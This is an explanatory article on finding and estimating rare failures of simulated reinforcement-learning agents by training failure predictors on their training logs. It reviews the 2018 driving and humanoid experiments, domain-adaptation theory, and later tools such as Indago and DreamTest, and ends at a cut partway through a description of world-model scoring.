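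The ranking itself fails when two agents have different strengths. Suppose an early checkpoint crashes on 20% of sharp bends and 2% of narrow bridges, and the finished agent crashes on 0.01% of the bends and 0.5% of the bridges. Training has made both kinds of track safer, but bends have improved so much more that bridges are now the more dangerous. The Rasch model rules out this reversal because it assumes that training lowers the logit of the crash rate by the same amount for both. Here it falls by 7.8 for bends and 1.4 for bridges.

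A tester whose predictor still uses the early ranking would keep testing bends and need about 10,000 runs to see a crash, compared with about 200 if they tested bridges. Curves can also cross because the agent gets worse at something, such as handling long straights once it drives faster. Exam designers check for a similar effect called *differential item functioning*, in which people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly.

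### When agents share only their failure modes

The weakest of the three assumptions is that every failure mode of the target agent also occurs in at least one source agent. The source agents don't have to fail in the same proportions as the target agent, and the order of situations by likelihood of failure can even differ. Different source agents can also supply different failure modes. If early checkpoints crash on bends and later ones on bridges, their combined records cover both failure modes of a target agent that occasionally crashes on each.

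Even this assumption is stronger than failure search needs, since a search can succeed with a single shared failure mode.

The failures also have to appear in the training data often enough for the predictor to learn them. Suppose a source agent crashes in one run out of ten in region B, and only one situation in 10,000 belongs to B. A log of 300,000 episodes would then contain about 30 visits to B and three crashes there, which may be too few even though the agents share the failure mode.

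Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, expect that as a system improves, some earlier failures will disappear and others will occur only under a narrower range of conditions. Suppose an early checkpoint crashes on every bend with a radius under 30 metres, and the finished agent crashes only on bends under 10 metres. Testers can still use the checkpoint's failures to find the right kind of track. The predictor will overestimate the risk on bends between 10 and 30 metres, which wastes test runs but doesn't cause testers to miss failures.

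### Describing the agent to the predictor

A predictor can allow for differences between agents if its input includes information about the agent as well as the initial condition. Uesato and colleagues gave their neural network two numbers about the agent along with the initial condition. The first was training progress, the current training step divided by the total number of steps. The second was the amount of exploration noise, divided by its maximum. Exploration noise is a random disturbance added to an agent's actions during training so that it tries things it would not otherwise do. They trained the humanoid agent by running many copies at once, with noise levels spread evenly from 0 to 0.4.

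With this input, the predictor can learn that failures become rarer as training goes on and more common as noise increases. Because a neural network can combine its inputs freely, it can also learn that the agent improves faster on bends than on bridges, provided the data contain enough crashes on both. The predictor can therefore handle curves that cross if they do so within the recorded part of training.

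The predictor gives the same prediction for any two agents with the same descriptor, however differently they behave. Training runs that start from different random numbers may produce agents with different weaknesses, but all finish with a training progress of 1 and noise of 0. The driving agent sampled its actions from its learned probabilities during training but always took the most likely action in the tests, which roughly halved its failure rate. Training progress does not reflect that difference. If the change halved the risk everywhere, it would not harm the predictor, but if it removed the failures on bends and left those on bridges, the predictor would get the ratio of bend failures to bridge failures wrong.

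Training progress is an imperfect measure of ability too. Uesato and colleagues measured the failure rates of 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training and found that later versions were not always more reliable. A predictor that has learned a smooth decline in failure rate will miss these reversals. Under the product form, this would only be an error in h, and therefore harmless.

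Predicting for an agent that falls between two source agents is *interpolation*, and predicting for one beyond all of them is *extrapolation*. Suppose the source agents are checkpoints at 70%, 80% and 90% of training, which crash on 10%, 3% and 1% of bends. For a checkpoint at 85%, the predictor has crash data from both earlier and later in training, so a value between 3% and 1% is a sensible guess. The finished agent comes after all three checkpoints, so the predictor can only continue the trend, which would give about 0.3%. The true rate could be zero if the agent has mastered bends, or still 1% if it has stopped improving.

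The finished agent without noise is always at the edge of the recorded range. The log may contain episodes from very similar agents, but hardly any of those episodes end in failure, so the predictor has to rely on trends among earlier and noisier agents. An extrapolation error cancels out if it is the same for all situations, but not if it affects some failure modes more than others. Where the source agents never failed, the predictor has no upward trend to continue.

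### The term that needs target failures

Using a classifier on data that differ from its training data is a general problem in machine learning, known as *domain adaptation*. One example is a spam filter trained on other people's email. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of such a classifier. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples, it is

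ε_T ≤ ε_S + D/2 + λ.

Here ε_S and ε_T are the classifier's error rates on the source and on the target. In rare-failure testing, ε_S is how often the classifier wrongly predicts the outcome of a source agent's run, which the tester can measure from the training log.

D is a distance between the inputs in the two settings. Two classifiers of the kind being trained may disagree at different rates on source inputs and target inputs, and D is twice the largest difference in those rates that any such pair can produce. Estimating D requires only the inputs, so a tester can do it from a list of tracks without running an agent. D is zero if the source and target agents drive tracks drawn from the same distribution. It was above zero in the DeepMind driving experiments because the agent trained on sharper turns than it met in the tests.

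λ (lambda) is the lowest total error that any single classifier of this kind could achieve on the source and the target together. A small λ means that one rule can predict the failures of both agents well. Estimating it requires the outcomes of target runs. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough target data to do this accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier in the first place. In their own experiments, which classified product reviews as positive or negative, they treated λ as negligible. That was reasonable, since words of praise mean much the same in a book review as in a review of kitchen equipment. Training an agent, on the other hand, is meant to change which situations it fails in.

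When the inputs have the same distribution, a simpler version of the bound applies. ε_T is at most ε_S plus the average difference between the source and target agents' failure probabilities over all situations. Ben-David and colleagues expect the corresponding difference to be small in ordinary applications. But if the target agent has a new failure mode, the difference includes all the failures the tester is trying to find.

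Testing the agents on identical tracks does not remove the difficulty. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the source and target inputs, after a transformation that aligns them, are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct answer in the source is 1 for the upper half and 0 for the lower half, and in the target it is the reverse. Every classifier is therefore wrong about each point in exactly one of the two settings, so its two error rates add up to 1, and improving it on the source makes it worse on the target.

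Other versions of the theory have the same gap. The bound in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) contains a different term for the mismatch between source and target labels, which also cannot be estimated without target labels. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), researchers have analysed how to estimate λ consistently, but their analyses assume that some target labels are available.

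Adding more source agents does not solve the problem either. Ben-David and colleagues derive a bound for several sources with the same inputs as the target, in which an average of the sources' λ values replaces the single λ. More episodes reduce the sampling error but not this average, and each λ in it depends on the target agent's failures.

The bound shows which information is missing, but its numerical value means little for rare failures. Suppose the source agent fails once in 100 runs and the target agent once in 10,000. A classifier that always predicts "no failure" has error rates of 1% and 0.01%, so λ is at most 1.01%, even though this classifier misses every failure. Successful target runs can lower the upper limit on λ because they are evidence that the target agent rarely fails, but the tester needs some target failures to check whether the classifier would catch them.

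### A new failure mode with no trace in the source data

A predictor can be perfectly accurate for the source agents and useless for the target. For example, the driving agent in the DeepMind experiments earned more reward the faster it went along the track, so suppose that training stops an agent from crashing on bends and also makes it faster. The table compares two agents that this training could produce, one that is safe everywhere and one that has started to crash on long straights.

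| Tracks | Share of all tracks | Source agents | Safe agent | Fast agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bends | 1% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Long straights | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| All others | 98.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall failure rate | | 0.2% | 0 | 0.01% |

A log of 300,000 source episodes contains about 3,000 drives on sharp bends, with 600 crashes, and 300 drives on long straights, with no crashes. The source agents behave the same way no matter which of the two agents training later produces, so the log is equally likely in both cases and gives the tester no evidence about which agent is under test.

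Suppose the tester also runs the target agent on 3,000 random tracks and sees no crash. The safe agent would certainly produce this result, and the fast agent would produce it 74% of the time. A tester who initially thought the two equally likely should now assign a 57% probability to the target being the safe agent. The tester would need about 30,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fast agent crash, the same number as without the source data.

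Tests chosen by the predictor provide even less evidence. With batches of 1,000, nearly every batch contains a sharp bend, so the search almost always picks one, and neither agent ever crashes on sharp bends. After 10,000 tests without a crash, the tester would still have almost no reason to prefer one agent to the other. Importance sampling does slightly better because it occasionally accepts other tracks. If f is 0.2 on bends and 0.000001 elsewhere, 1,000 runs at α = 1/2 have about a 2% chance of including a crash by the fast agent, compared with nearly 10% for 1,000 random runs.

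The same problem arises with any group of situations in which the source agents have never failed. Two target agents could differ only in those situations, one safe and one not, and the source data would fit both equally well. A larger log from the same source agents or a more powerful network would therefore not distinguish them. Clean target runs help only if they include enough of those situations. An engineer who noticed that the agent had become faster might well suspect the long straights, but that suspicion would come from knowing how cars crash, not from the record of failures.

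The predictor can also miss a failure mode that the source agents already had. Suppose they also crashed on 10% of a certain kind of straight, but only one track in 100,000 was of that kind. The log would contain about three drives on such tracks, and there is a 73% chance that all three would end safely. In that case, the predictor would learn to treat these tracks as safe. If training then eliminated the crashes on bends but not this weakness, the finished agent would fail once in a million episodes, always on these tracks.

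*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers three common assumptions: the source and target inputs are similar, one classifier works well for both, and the same input has the same chance of each label in both. It proves that if either of the first two fails, no algorithm without labelled examples from the target is guaranteed to succeed, even if the other two hold. In testing agents, the third assumption is false because the target agent is supposed to fail less often than the source agents in the same situations. The tester can make the inputs similar by drawing tracks from the same distribution, but has to assume that one classifier works well for both the source and target agents, or check this against the target agent's own failures.

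A tester who can justify the assumption of shared failure modes can set a much lower limit on the target agent's failure rate. Suppose the agent passes 1,000 tests on sharp bends. Its failure rate there is then below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Sharp bends occur on 1% of tracks, so they contribute at most 0.003% to the overall failure rate. If the agent can fail only where the source agents failed, its overall rate is also at most 0.003%, which is 100 times lower than the 0.3% limit from 1,000 clean runs on random tracks. Without the assumption, the tests on bends set no useful limit on the overall rate, and the fast agent would have passed all of them.

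## The 2018 experiments on driving and humanoid agents

The source agents' records cannot show whether the target agent fails in the same situations, so this has to be tested on real pairs of agents. Uesato and colleagues chose two simulated tasks in which failures were rare but still common enough to count by brute force, so they could check the predictor's results against very long random tests. They presented the work in 2019 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

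### The two tasks

The first agent drives a car alone around a track in TORCS, an open-source racing game. At each step it receives 15 numbers that describe its position, its speed and the nearby track, and it earns a reward proportional to its speed along the centre line. Hitting a wall counts as a failure, ends the episode and brings a large penalty. The initial condition is the shape of the track, defined by the positions and curvatures of a set of waypoints. The experimenters chose the waypoints at random and rejected any track that crossed itself.

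Uesato and colleagues trained five copies of the driving agent in parallel, for about 270,000 episodes each. They wanted to study rare failures, which required a reliable agent, so they trained it on tracks with sharper turns than those in the tests. This cut the failure rate about 20-fold, but it also meant that the predictor learned from harder tracks than those on which it would have to predict failures.

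The second agent keeps a simulated human body standing in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The body can move its joints in 21 ways, and the agent observes 67 numbers describing their angles, speeds and positions. The agent's reward rises with the height of the body's head. An episode ends in failure if the body falls, meaning its head drops below 0.7 metres.

Each humanoid episode starts from a standing pose. Some poses are impossible to recover from, so a fall from one of those would not reveal a flaw in the agent. Uesato and colleagues therefore took the poses from 100,000 recorded runs of another trained agent, leaving out the first ten seconds of each run and every run that ended in a fall. This produced 60 million poses, so the agent was unlikely to start from the same one twice. They also added 1,000 recordings of the other agent to the training data, which cut the failure rate to about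 a quarter. Training took about 275,000 episodes.

### The two predictors

Uesato and colleagues trained both predictors only on the training logs, using the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid, so building them required no extra episodes.

The driving predictor was an ordinary neural network with four layers of 32 units and a sigmoid output. It trained in four and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

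Failures of the best humanoid agents were so rare that Uesato and colleagues used a different design, which compares each new pose directly with recorded ones. A small network turns the pose and the two numbers about the agent (training progress and exploration noise) into a point in a 16-dimensional space. The predictor then finds the 32 nearest recorded episodes and gives each a weight w = e^(−d²/2), where d is its distance from the new point. The prediction is

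f = (b + total weight of the neighbours that fell) / (2b + total weight of all neighbours).

The number b is a *pseudocount*, which the network learns along with its other parameters. It has the same effect as adding b imaginary falls and b imaginary successes to the neighbours.

Suppose b is 0.01. If none of a pose's 32 neighbours led to a fall and their weights add up to 20, then f is 0.01/20.02, or about 0.0005. If one of those neighbours, with a weight of 0.6, did lead to a fall, f rises to 0.03. One recorded fall therefore raises the prediction for every pose close to it, while an ordinary network might hardly respond to a few falls among 200,000 episodes. For a pose far from anything in the log, the weights might add up to only 0.001, and f would then be 0.48. The prediction moves towards one half when the log has no similar poses, and it never reaches zero, so importance sampling remains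 unbiased.

Uesato and colleagues chose the number of layers in the driving predictor and the number of neighbours in the humanoid predictor by checking predictions on held-out training episodes. They did not adjust these settings, or the batch size of the search, to improve the failure search. A real tester, who wants to find one failure with a limited number of runs, could not make such adjustments either.

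### Finding a failure

For each task, Uesato and colleagues tested five agents. They ran each agent for at least 5 million episodes on random situations and 20,000 on situations picked by the predictor. They continued past the first failure because the length of a single search depends heavily on luck. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find one failure, calculated by dividing the number of episodes by the number of failures.

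| Task and method | Lowest of five agents | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, random testing | 200 | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| Driving, with predictor | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Humanoid, random testing | 60,000 | 110,000 | 180,000 |
| Humanoid, with predictor | 19 | 33 | 56 |

The median speed-up was 198-fold in driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the median humanoid agent fall at least once, which is more than the agent needed for its whole training.

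The gain is smaller when measured in time. Random testing took 77 hours to find a humanoid failure, and the guided search took six minutes. At the speed of the random tests, 33 episodes last less than a minute and a half, so most of the six minutes was presumably spent drawing and scoring some 330,000 poses. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, and the speed-up is 61-fold with that time included. Kohli and colleagues leave out the training time when they summarize the result as finding failures in minutes instead of days. However, the tester needs to train the predictor only once and can then use it to look for as many failures as needed.

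Even the pose with the highest score out of 10,000 usually left the humanoid standing, since it fell only about once in 33 attempts. Larger batches improved the search further:

| Median episodes to a failure | A tenth of the usual batch | Usual batch | Ten times the usual batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (usual batch 1,000) | 23 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanoid (usual batch 10,000) | 173 | 33 | 11 |

These figures are good evidence that the predictor's highest scores did not go to harmless situations. If they had, larger batches would have made the search slower, as they did with the false alarms in region C of the earlier example. The figures do not show whether some dangerous situations also received low scores.

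Random testing is a weak baseline, so Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler way of using the training log. Their *replay* method reran the target agent in situations where the agent had failed during training. They started with failures from the copy of the agent that had the least exploration noise, most recent first, and then moved on to noisier copies. The median humanoid search took 10,000 episodes with replay, which is 11 times better than random testing but 300 times worse than the predictor. Most of the improvement therefore came from the predictor generalizing to poses that were not in the log.

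Replay can also run out of situations before it finds a failure, because the target agent may have learned to handle every recorded case while still failing in similar ones. This happened in one of the five humanoid searches and in all of the driving searches.

### Why estimation gained less

To judge the estimates, Uesato and colleagues first measured the true failure rates with 5 million random episodes for the driving agent and 20 million for the humanoid. They then repeated the estimation procedure many times with different numbers of runs and counted how often the estimate was within a factor of three of the true rate.

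In driving, the guided method needed 750 runs to estimate the failure probability within a factor of three 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. Estimation was about 15 times faster in driving and 34 times faster for the humanoid, while the search for failures was 198 and 3,100 times faster.

Random testing needs only about five failures for such a rough estimate, so estimating the humanoid's failure rate takes roughly five times as many runs as finding one failure (510,000 against 110,000). With the predictor, the estimate takes about 450 times as many runs as finding one failure (15,000 against 33). The predictor finds a failure in so few runs because the search can go straight to the worst situations, but an estimate also has to account for failures in the others.

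Some failures depend mainly on chance events during the episode, so choosing the initial condition does little to make them more common. Suppose an agent falls once in 100,000 episodes. Half of its falls come from one pose in 6,000, from which it falls 3% of the time. The other half are equally likely from any pose. With a perfect predictor and batches of 10,000 poses, finding a fall would take about 41 runs, which is 2,400 times faster than random testing. But estimating the failure rate with the best possible importance sampling would still take about half as many runs as random testing for the same relative standard error, because no choice of pose makes the second kind of fall more likely.

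The 34-fold gain suggests that the real humanoid's falls were more concentrated than this. Errors in f probably explain some of the remaining difference between search and estimation, because a search works well if the highest scores are right, while the precision of an estimate also depends on the scores of all the other situations in which the agent can fail.

### How well the tests covered the failures

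The guided estimates had low variance, and Uesato and colleagues take this as evidence that the predictor covered the agents' failures well. That inference is weak on its own, for the reasons both Chatterjee and Diaconis, and Choi and Glynn, give for distrusting the variance check. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn of the same danger for systems such as self-driving cars, whose inner workings are too complicated for the tester to analyse.

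The long random tests are much better evidence because they do not use the predictor, so each failure mode appears in them as often as it occurs in the environment. If the guided tests had missed the failure modes behind 90% of the humanoid's falls, most estimates would have been near a tenth of the true rate. But after 15,000 runs, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the true rate, so the predictor cannot have missed that large a share of the failures.

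A smaller gap could still have gone unnoticed, since an estimate can miss up to two-thirds of the failures and still be within a factor of three. Uesato and colleagues also plotted the results for a factor of two, and the guided method again did much better than random testing. Any failure modes it missed are therefore unlikely to have accounted for much more than half of all failures.

The random tests were precise enough for a stricter check, which is to compare the average of many guided estimates with the measured failure rate. Two standard errors were at most 5% of the measured rate in driving and 20% for the humanoid, so an average 30% below that rate would have been a clear sign that the guided tests were missing something. The published curves show only how many estimates fell inside the chosen interval, so they would not reveal a shortfall of that size.

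The failures from the random tests could also reveal which situations the predictor misses. The agent falls once in 110,000 episodes, so 20 million episodes contain about 180 falls. A tester could compute f for each fall's starting pose and see whether any group of similar poses had low scores. But a failure mode that occurs less than once in about 7 million episodes has more than a 5% chance of never appearing in the random tests.

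### Choosing among 50 checkpoints

Estimating failure rates with fewer test runs also helps an engineer decide which version of an agent to use. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 checkpoints of a humanoid agent at regular intervals during training and tried to find the most reliable one. They divided the test runs equally among the checkpoints, estimated each one's failure rate and picked the checkpoint with the lowest estimate. They did this five times with random testing and five times with the predictor.

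Tests guided by the predictor quickly eliminated the worst checkpoints, while with random testing the choice was still spread almost evenly across many of the 50. The largest budget in the comparison was 500,000 runs, or 10,000 for each checkpoint. A checkpoint that fails once in 30,000 runs has a 72% chance of completing 10,000 without a failure, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 90% chance. Many mediocre checkpoints therefore look as good as the best.

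The median checkpoint chosen with random testing failed once in 30,000 episodes, compared with once in 100,000 for the median checkpoint chosen with the predictor. Each of the five choices made with the predictor was better than all five made with random testing. The last checkpoint of training failed about once in 50,000 episodes, so simply using it would have been better than choosing with random testing but worse than choosing with the predictor.

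Uesato and colleagues measured the reliability of each checkpoint by running it on 160,000 random episodes, for a total of 8 million episodes and 231 days of processor time. Some later checkpoints were less reliable than earlier ones. They suggest this happened because an agent sees so few failures in training that there is little pressure to reduce them further. Its average reward, which depends mostly on ordinary episodes, usually keeps improving.

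It is hard to say how large these reversals were, because a good agent fails very few times in 160,000 episodes. The last checkpoint's rate of once in 50,000 corresponds to only about three failures. If all 50 checkpoints had a true failure rate of exactly once in 80,000 episodes, about seven of them would have shown no failures in this test and two or three would have shown five or more, so the measured rates would have varied a good deal without any real change.

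But chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The predictor-based choices came from separate runs, and the chosen checkpoints consistently did well in the random tests too. This agreement would not be expected if the differences between checkpoints were only noise. It is somewhat weaker evidence than five successes out of five suggest, because several repetitions may have picked the same checkpoint, and all ten choices were judged against the same random tests.

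### How close the source agents were to the target

In both tasks, the source agents and the target agent came from the same training run. They had the same network design and the same reward, and many of the source agents were only slightly earlier versions of the target. An agent is most likely to keep the weaknesses of its earlier versions under these conditions.

The humanoid predictor may have had an even easier task. Uesato and colleagues ran the failure search on the checkpoint from each training run that the predictor-based selection had rated most reliable, rather than on the last one. This is why the median failure rate in the search was one in 110,000, compared with one in 50,000 for the last checkpoint. If the selected checkpoint came from the middle of training, the log also contained episodes from later versions of the agent, and the predictor could interpolate between earlier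 and later versions. A company testing its newest agent would have data only from earlier versions.

The driving experiment was harder in one respect, because its predictor learned from tracks with sharp turns and then had to work on easier tracks, with an agent that no longer chose its actions at random. The predictor still found a crash in about five runs, so the relation between track shape and risk must have stayed much the same, at least for the most dangerous tracks.

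Uesato and colleagues report no experiment on how different the source and target agents can be before the method stops working. One test would be to train a predictor on only the first half of the log, use it on the final agent, and repeat this with later and later parts of the log. Comparing the number of episodes needed to find a failure each time would show how quickly old failures become less useful. Testers could do this with existing logs and checkpoints, without training any new agents.

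A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises AI safety research, found it plausible that agents fail in related but more frequent ways earlier in training, and said that this matched most of his experience with neural networks. He also asked when it would stop being true, and gave the example of an agent that learns late in training how to start a car. Until then, a car within reach is harmless, and the agent's earlier failures would give no warning of the new danger. The two 2018 tasks did not involve such a late discovery, because the racing car could hit a wall and the humanoid could fall over from the first episode.

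## Re-running recorded failures on the finished agent

A training log records one outcome for each situation, from the version of the agent being trained at the time. The finished agent may do better or worse in the same situation. Since 2018, software-testing researchers have built several failure predictors from such logs. One group has rerun thousands of the logged situations on the finished agent to see which outcomes stay the same.

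### Indago and its training log

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) turns the 2018 idea into a public tool called Indago and tries it on three simulated agents. The first parks a car among other parked cars, and fails if it hits one of them or runs out of time. The second makes a humanoid robot walk, and fails if the robot falls. The third steers a small car along a track in the DonkeyCar simulator, and fails if the car leaves the track.

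Indago's predictor is a small neural network with one to four layers of 32 units. Its input is the initial condition, written as 24 numbers for parking and driving and 47 for the humanoid. Unlike the input to the 2018 predictors, it doesn't include which version of the agent produced the outcome. Failures are rare in the log, so Biagiola and Tonella gave them more weight in training. If 3% of the episodes are failures, each failure counts about 32 times as much as a success.

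As in 2018, the beginning of the log is of little use because the agent still fails nearly everywhere. Dropping more of the early log leaves fewer failures, but they come from agents closer to the finished one. Biagiola and Tonella tried dropping between 5% and 80% of the log. They chose the classifier with the highest *precision* (the share of predicted failures that were real) among those with a *recall* (the share of real failures that were predicted) of at least 10%.

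| Task | Share of log dropped | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 50% | 24% | 17% |
| Humanoid | 10% | 62% | 48% |
| Driving | 30% | 25% | 12% |

These scores are weak evidence about the finished agent. The test episodes came from the whole log except the first 5%, so they include failures by early versions of the agent. The humanoid classifier used the most early data and scored best, perhaps partly because early failures are easier to predict. The best cut-off also depends on the type of predictor. In a bachelor's thesis, *XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Ramai (2025) trained a set of decision trees on the same parking log and got the best results by dropping 25% of it.

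If a log contains very few failures, near misses can help. Biagiola and Tonella trained a second set of agents on easier situations, which left only 17 failures in the parking log and 13 in the driving log. They trained a network to predict how close each episode came to failure, using measures such as the car's greatest distance from the centre of the road. In driving, a search guided by this network found 10 failures in 100 tests, compared with 3 for the classifier. For the humanoid, it found 12 instead of 3. The network made no difference in parking, where the only measure of a near miss was how long the episode lasted.

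### Searching from old failures

Instead of picking the highest-scoring of many random situations, as the 2018 method does, Indago alters a situation step by step to raise its score. Its hill-climbing version works as follows:

1. Start from a situation in which an earlier version of the agent failed, or from a random one.
2. Calculate which parameter of the situation has the most effect on the predicted failure score.
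3. Make several copies with that parameter changed, keeping only valid ones (a track may not cross itself, for example).
4. Keep the copy with the highest score and go back to step 2 until time runs out.
5. Run the agent on the result.

A second version uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of situations and also combines parts of two situations into a new one.

Biagiola and Tonella had each method propose 100 situations, with the same computing time for each proposal. They ran the agent ten times in each humanoid and driving situation, because those simulators are partly random, and counted a failure only if more than half of the runs failed. The table gives the average number of failures per 100 situations. Both of Indago's searches started from recorded failures.

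| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2018 method | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replaying recorded failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing, which found 50% more failures than the 2018 method on average and more varied ones than the genetic algorithm. Part of hill climbing's advantage in driving comes from all methods having the same time limit, since altering an existing track is faster than generating a valid one at random.

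In parking, replaying old failures without a predictor found more failures than either search. So some of the failures credited to a search that starts from the log may be old ones it found again.

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, kept Indago's predictor but changed the search to favour situations unlike those already chosen. They counted distinct kinds of failure by grouping failed episodes by the car's path or the robot's height. In parking, their method found fewer failures than Indago's genetic algorithm (a median of 10 against 14.5) but more distinct kinds (7 against 5). In driving it found 5.5 kinds against 3, and for the humanoid both methods found one. This kind of search gains variety by accepting somewhat lower scores, but it is still unlikely to reach a failure mode that the predictor rates as safe.

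### How many recorded failures survive

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) developed a new predictor for the same three tasks and reran most of the logged situations on the finished agents. The *recorded label* is the outcome in the log, and the *fresh label* is the outcome of the rerun.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations rerun | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
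| Failure rate, recorded labels | 2.6% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| Failure rate, fresh labels | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Recorded failures that then passed | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Recorded passes that then failed | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Share of recorded failures that vanished (calculated) | 60% | 59% | 38% |
| Share of final failures logged as passes (calculated) | 30% | 57% | 44% |

The last two rows are approximate calculations from the published rates. In parking, about 118 of the 4,547 situations (2.6%) were recorded as failures. When re-run on the finished agent, 71 of these (60%) passed and 47 failed again. Another 20 situations that had been recorded as passes also failed, and these made up 30% of the 67 final failures.

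Only 2% of all labels changed in parking, 8% for the humanoid and 10% in DonkeyCar. These figures overstate the log's reliability, because most episodes are successes and remain so.

Recorded failures still help predict where the finished agent will fail. By the same calculation, the finished parking agent failed in about 40% of the situations with a recorded failure and in 0.45% of the others, so failure was nearly 90 times as likely where one had been recorded. The corresponding rates were 41% and 4.1% for the humanoid and 62% and 6.4% for the DonkeyCar agent, a ratio of about ten in both tasks.

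### A changed agent or chance

A label can change even if the agent does not. If the same agent starts twice from a pose where it falls 40% of the time, the two outcomes will differ in 48% of cases.

An unchanged agent should produce about as many changes from failure to pass as from pass to failure. The humanoid's counts, 439 and 406, differ by 33, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 29 (the square root of the total number of changes). An unchanged agent that fell 42% of the time from 16.3% of poses, and never from the rest, would produce about 423 changes in each direction and 306 repeated falls if run twice from each of the 10,658 poses. The humanoid had about 307 repeated falls. Its results therefore fit an agent whose weaknesses stayed the same, even though 59% of its recorded failures did not recur. They would also fit an agent that had lost some weaknesses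 and gained a similar number of new ones.

In parking, the counts of 71 and 20 are too uneven to be due to chance, so the finished agent did better than the versions in the log. Part of the improvement may come from switching off exploration noise. In DonkeyCar, 291 situations changed from pass to failure and 227 changed from failure to pass. That is a difference of 64, while chance would typically produce a difference of 23, so the finished agent seems to have done slightly worse on these tracks than earlier versions.

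Xu and colleagues acknowledge that labels from single runs are noisy. Repeated runs would estimate the probability of failure, f\*(x), in each situation. An agent that falls 42% of the time from some pose has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of staying up 20 times in a row, so 20 passes would show that the pose had become safer for it. Rerunning every recorded humanoid failure 20 times would take about 15,000 episodes. But to know whether the agent had changed, the tester would also need to run the earlier version repeatedly, which requires a saved checkpoint.

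With repeated runs, the results also depend on what counts as a failure. Under Biagiola and Tonella's rule, a pose with a 42% chance of a fall has only a 20% chance of counting as a failure. This may be one reason they found only one failure when replaying recorded humanoid failures, although their agent was also more reliable than the one Xu and colleagues tested.

### Ranking scores on recorded and fresh labels

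Because so many recorded failures don't recur on the finished agent, a predictor trained on them might do much worse there. Xu and colleagues checked this with two measures of how well a predictor ranks situations. Both use a list of situations sorted from highest to lowest predicted risk, with a cut-off that moves down the list. Everything above the cut-off counts as a predicted failure, so moving it down raises recall but usually lowers precision.

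- *AUPRC*, the area under the precision–recall curve, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.
- *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success.

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 for any agent. Their AUPRC equals the failure rate, or *base rate*, because any part of a randomly ordered list contains failures in that proportion. An AUPRC of 0.12 is therefore hardly better than random scores for an agent that fails 10% of the time, but more than eight times the base rate for the parking agent, which fails 1.4% of the time.

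The table compares DreamTest, the predictor that Xu and colleagues built, with Indago's type of classifier. Both learned only from recorded labels.

| Task and labels | Base rate | AUPRC, DreamTest | AUPRC, Indago | AUROC, DreamTest | AUROC, Indago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, recorded | 0.026 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.832 | 0.648 |
| Parking, fresh | 0.014 | 0.120 | 0.061 | 0.817 | 0.684 |
| Humanoid, recorded | 0.070 | 0.210 | 0.153 | 0.806 | 0.705 |
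| Humanoid, fresh | 0.066 | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.802 | 0.710 |
| DonkeyCar, recorded | 0.115 | 0.393 | 0.213 | 0.830 | 0.696 |
| DonkeyCar, fresh | 0.128 | 0.422 | 0.235 | 0.829 | 0.690 |

The scores barely differ between recorded and fresh labels. DreamTest's AUPRC in parking fell by 23%, but the base rate fell by nearly half. The predictors seem to have learned which situations are difficult for many versions of the agent. If they had mainly learned weaknesses that later disappeared, they would have ranked the fresh failures much worse. A pose can be risky for both the old and the new agent even if only one of the two runs ended in a fall.

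The evidence is weaker than the close agreement suggests. The humanoid agent may hardly have changed, so similar scores would be expected. The parking agent clearly changed, but each of its test sets contained only about 15 final failures, and DreamTest's AUROC on fresh labels had a standard deviation of 0.07 between test sets. Neither measure would reveal a small new failure mode. If one final failure in ten came from a new mode that the predictor ranked no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.83 would fall only to about 0.80.

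Xu and colleagues also tested DreamTest on situations outside the range of the training data. On the 20% of DonkeyCar tracks with the most total curvature, its ranking was worse than on ordinary tracks, with AUROC falling from 0.83 to 0.75. Its AUPRC was nevertheless higher, at 0.475, presumably because failures are more common on such tracks and a higher base rate can raise AUPRC. For parking spaces that were absent from the training data, AUROC fell to 0.63.

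### Simulating the episode

Indago's classifier learns from one label per episode, but the log also contains the observations, actions and rewards from every step. DreamTest uses these to train a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what happens next. The world model can also learn from successful episodes, which helps when failures are scarce.

To score a new situation, DreamTest runs an episode inside the world model without using the real simulator:

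1. Convert the initial condition into an internal state.
2. Predict the agent's next action, using a part of the network trained to imitate the actions in the log.
3. Predict the next internal state, with some randomness.
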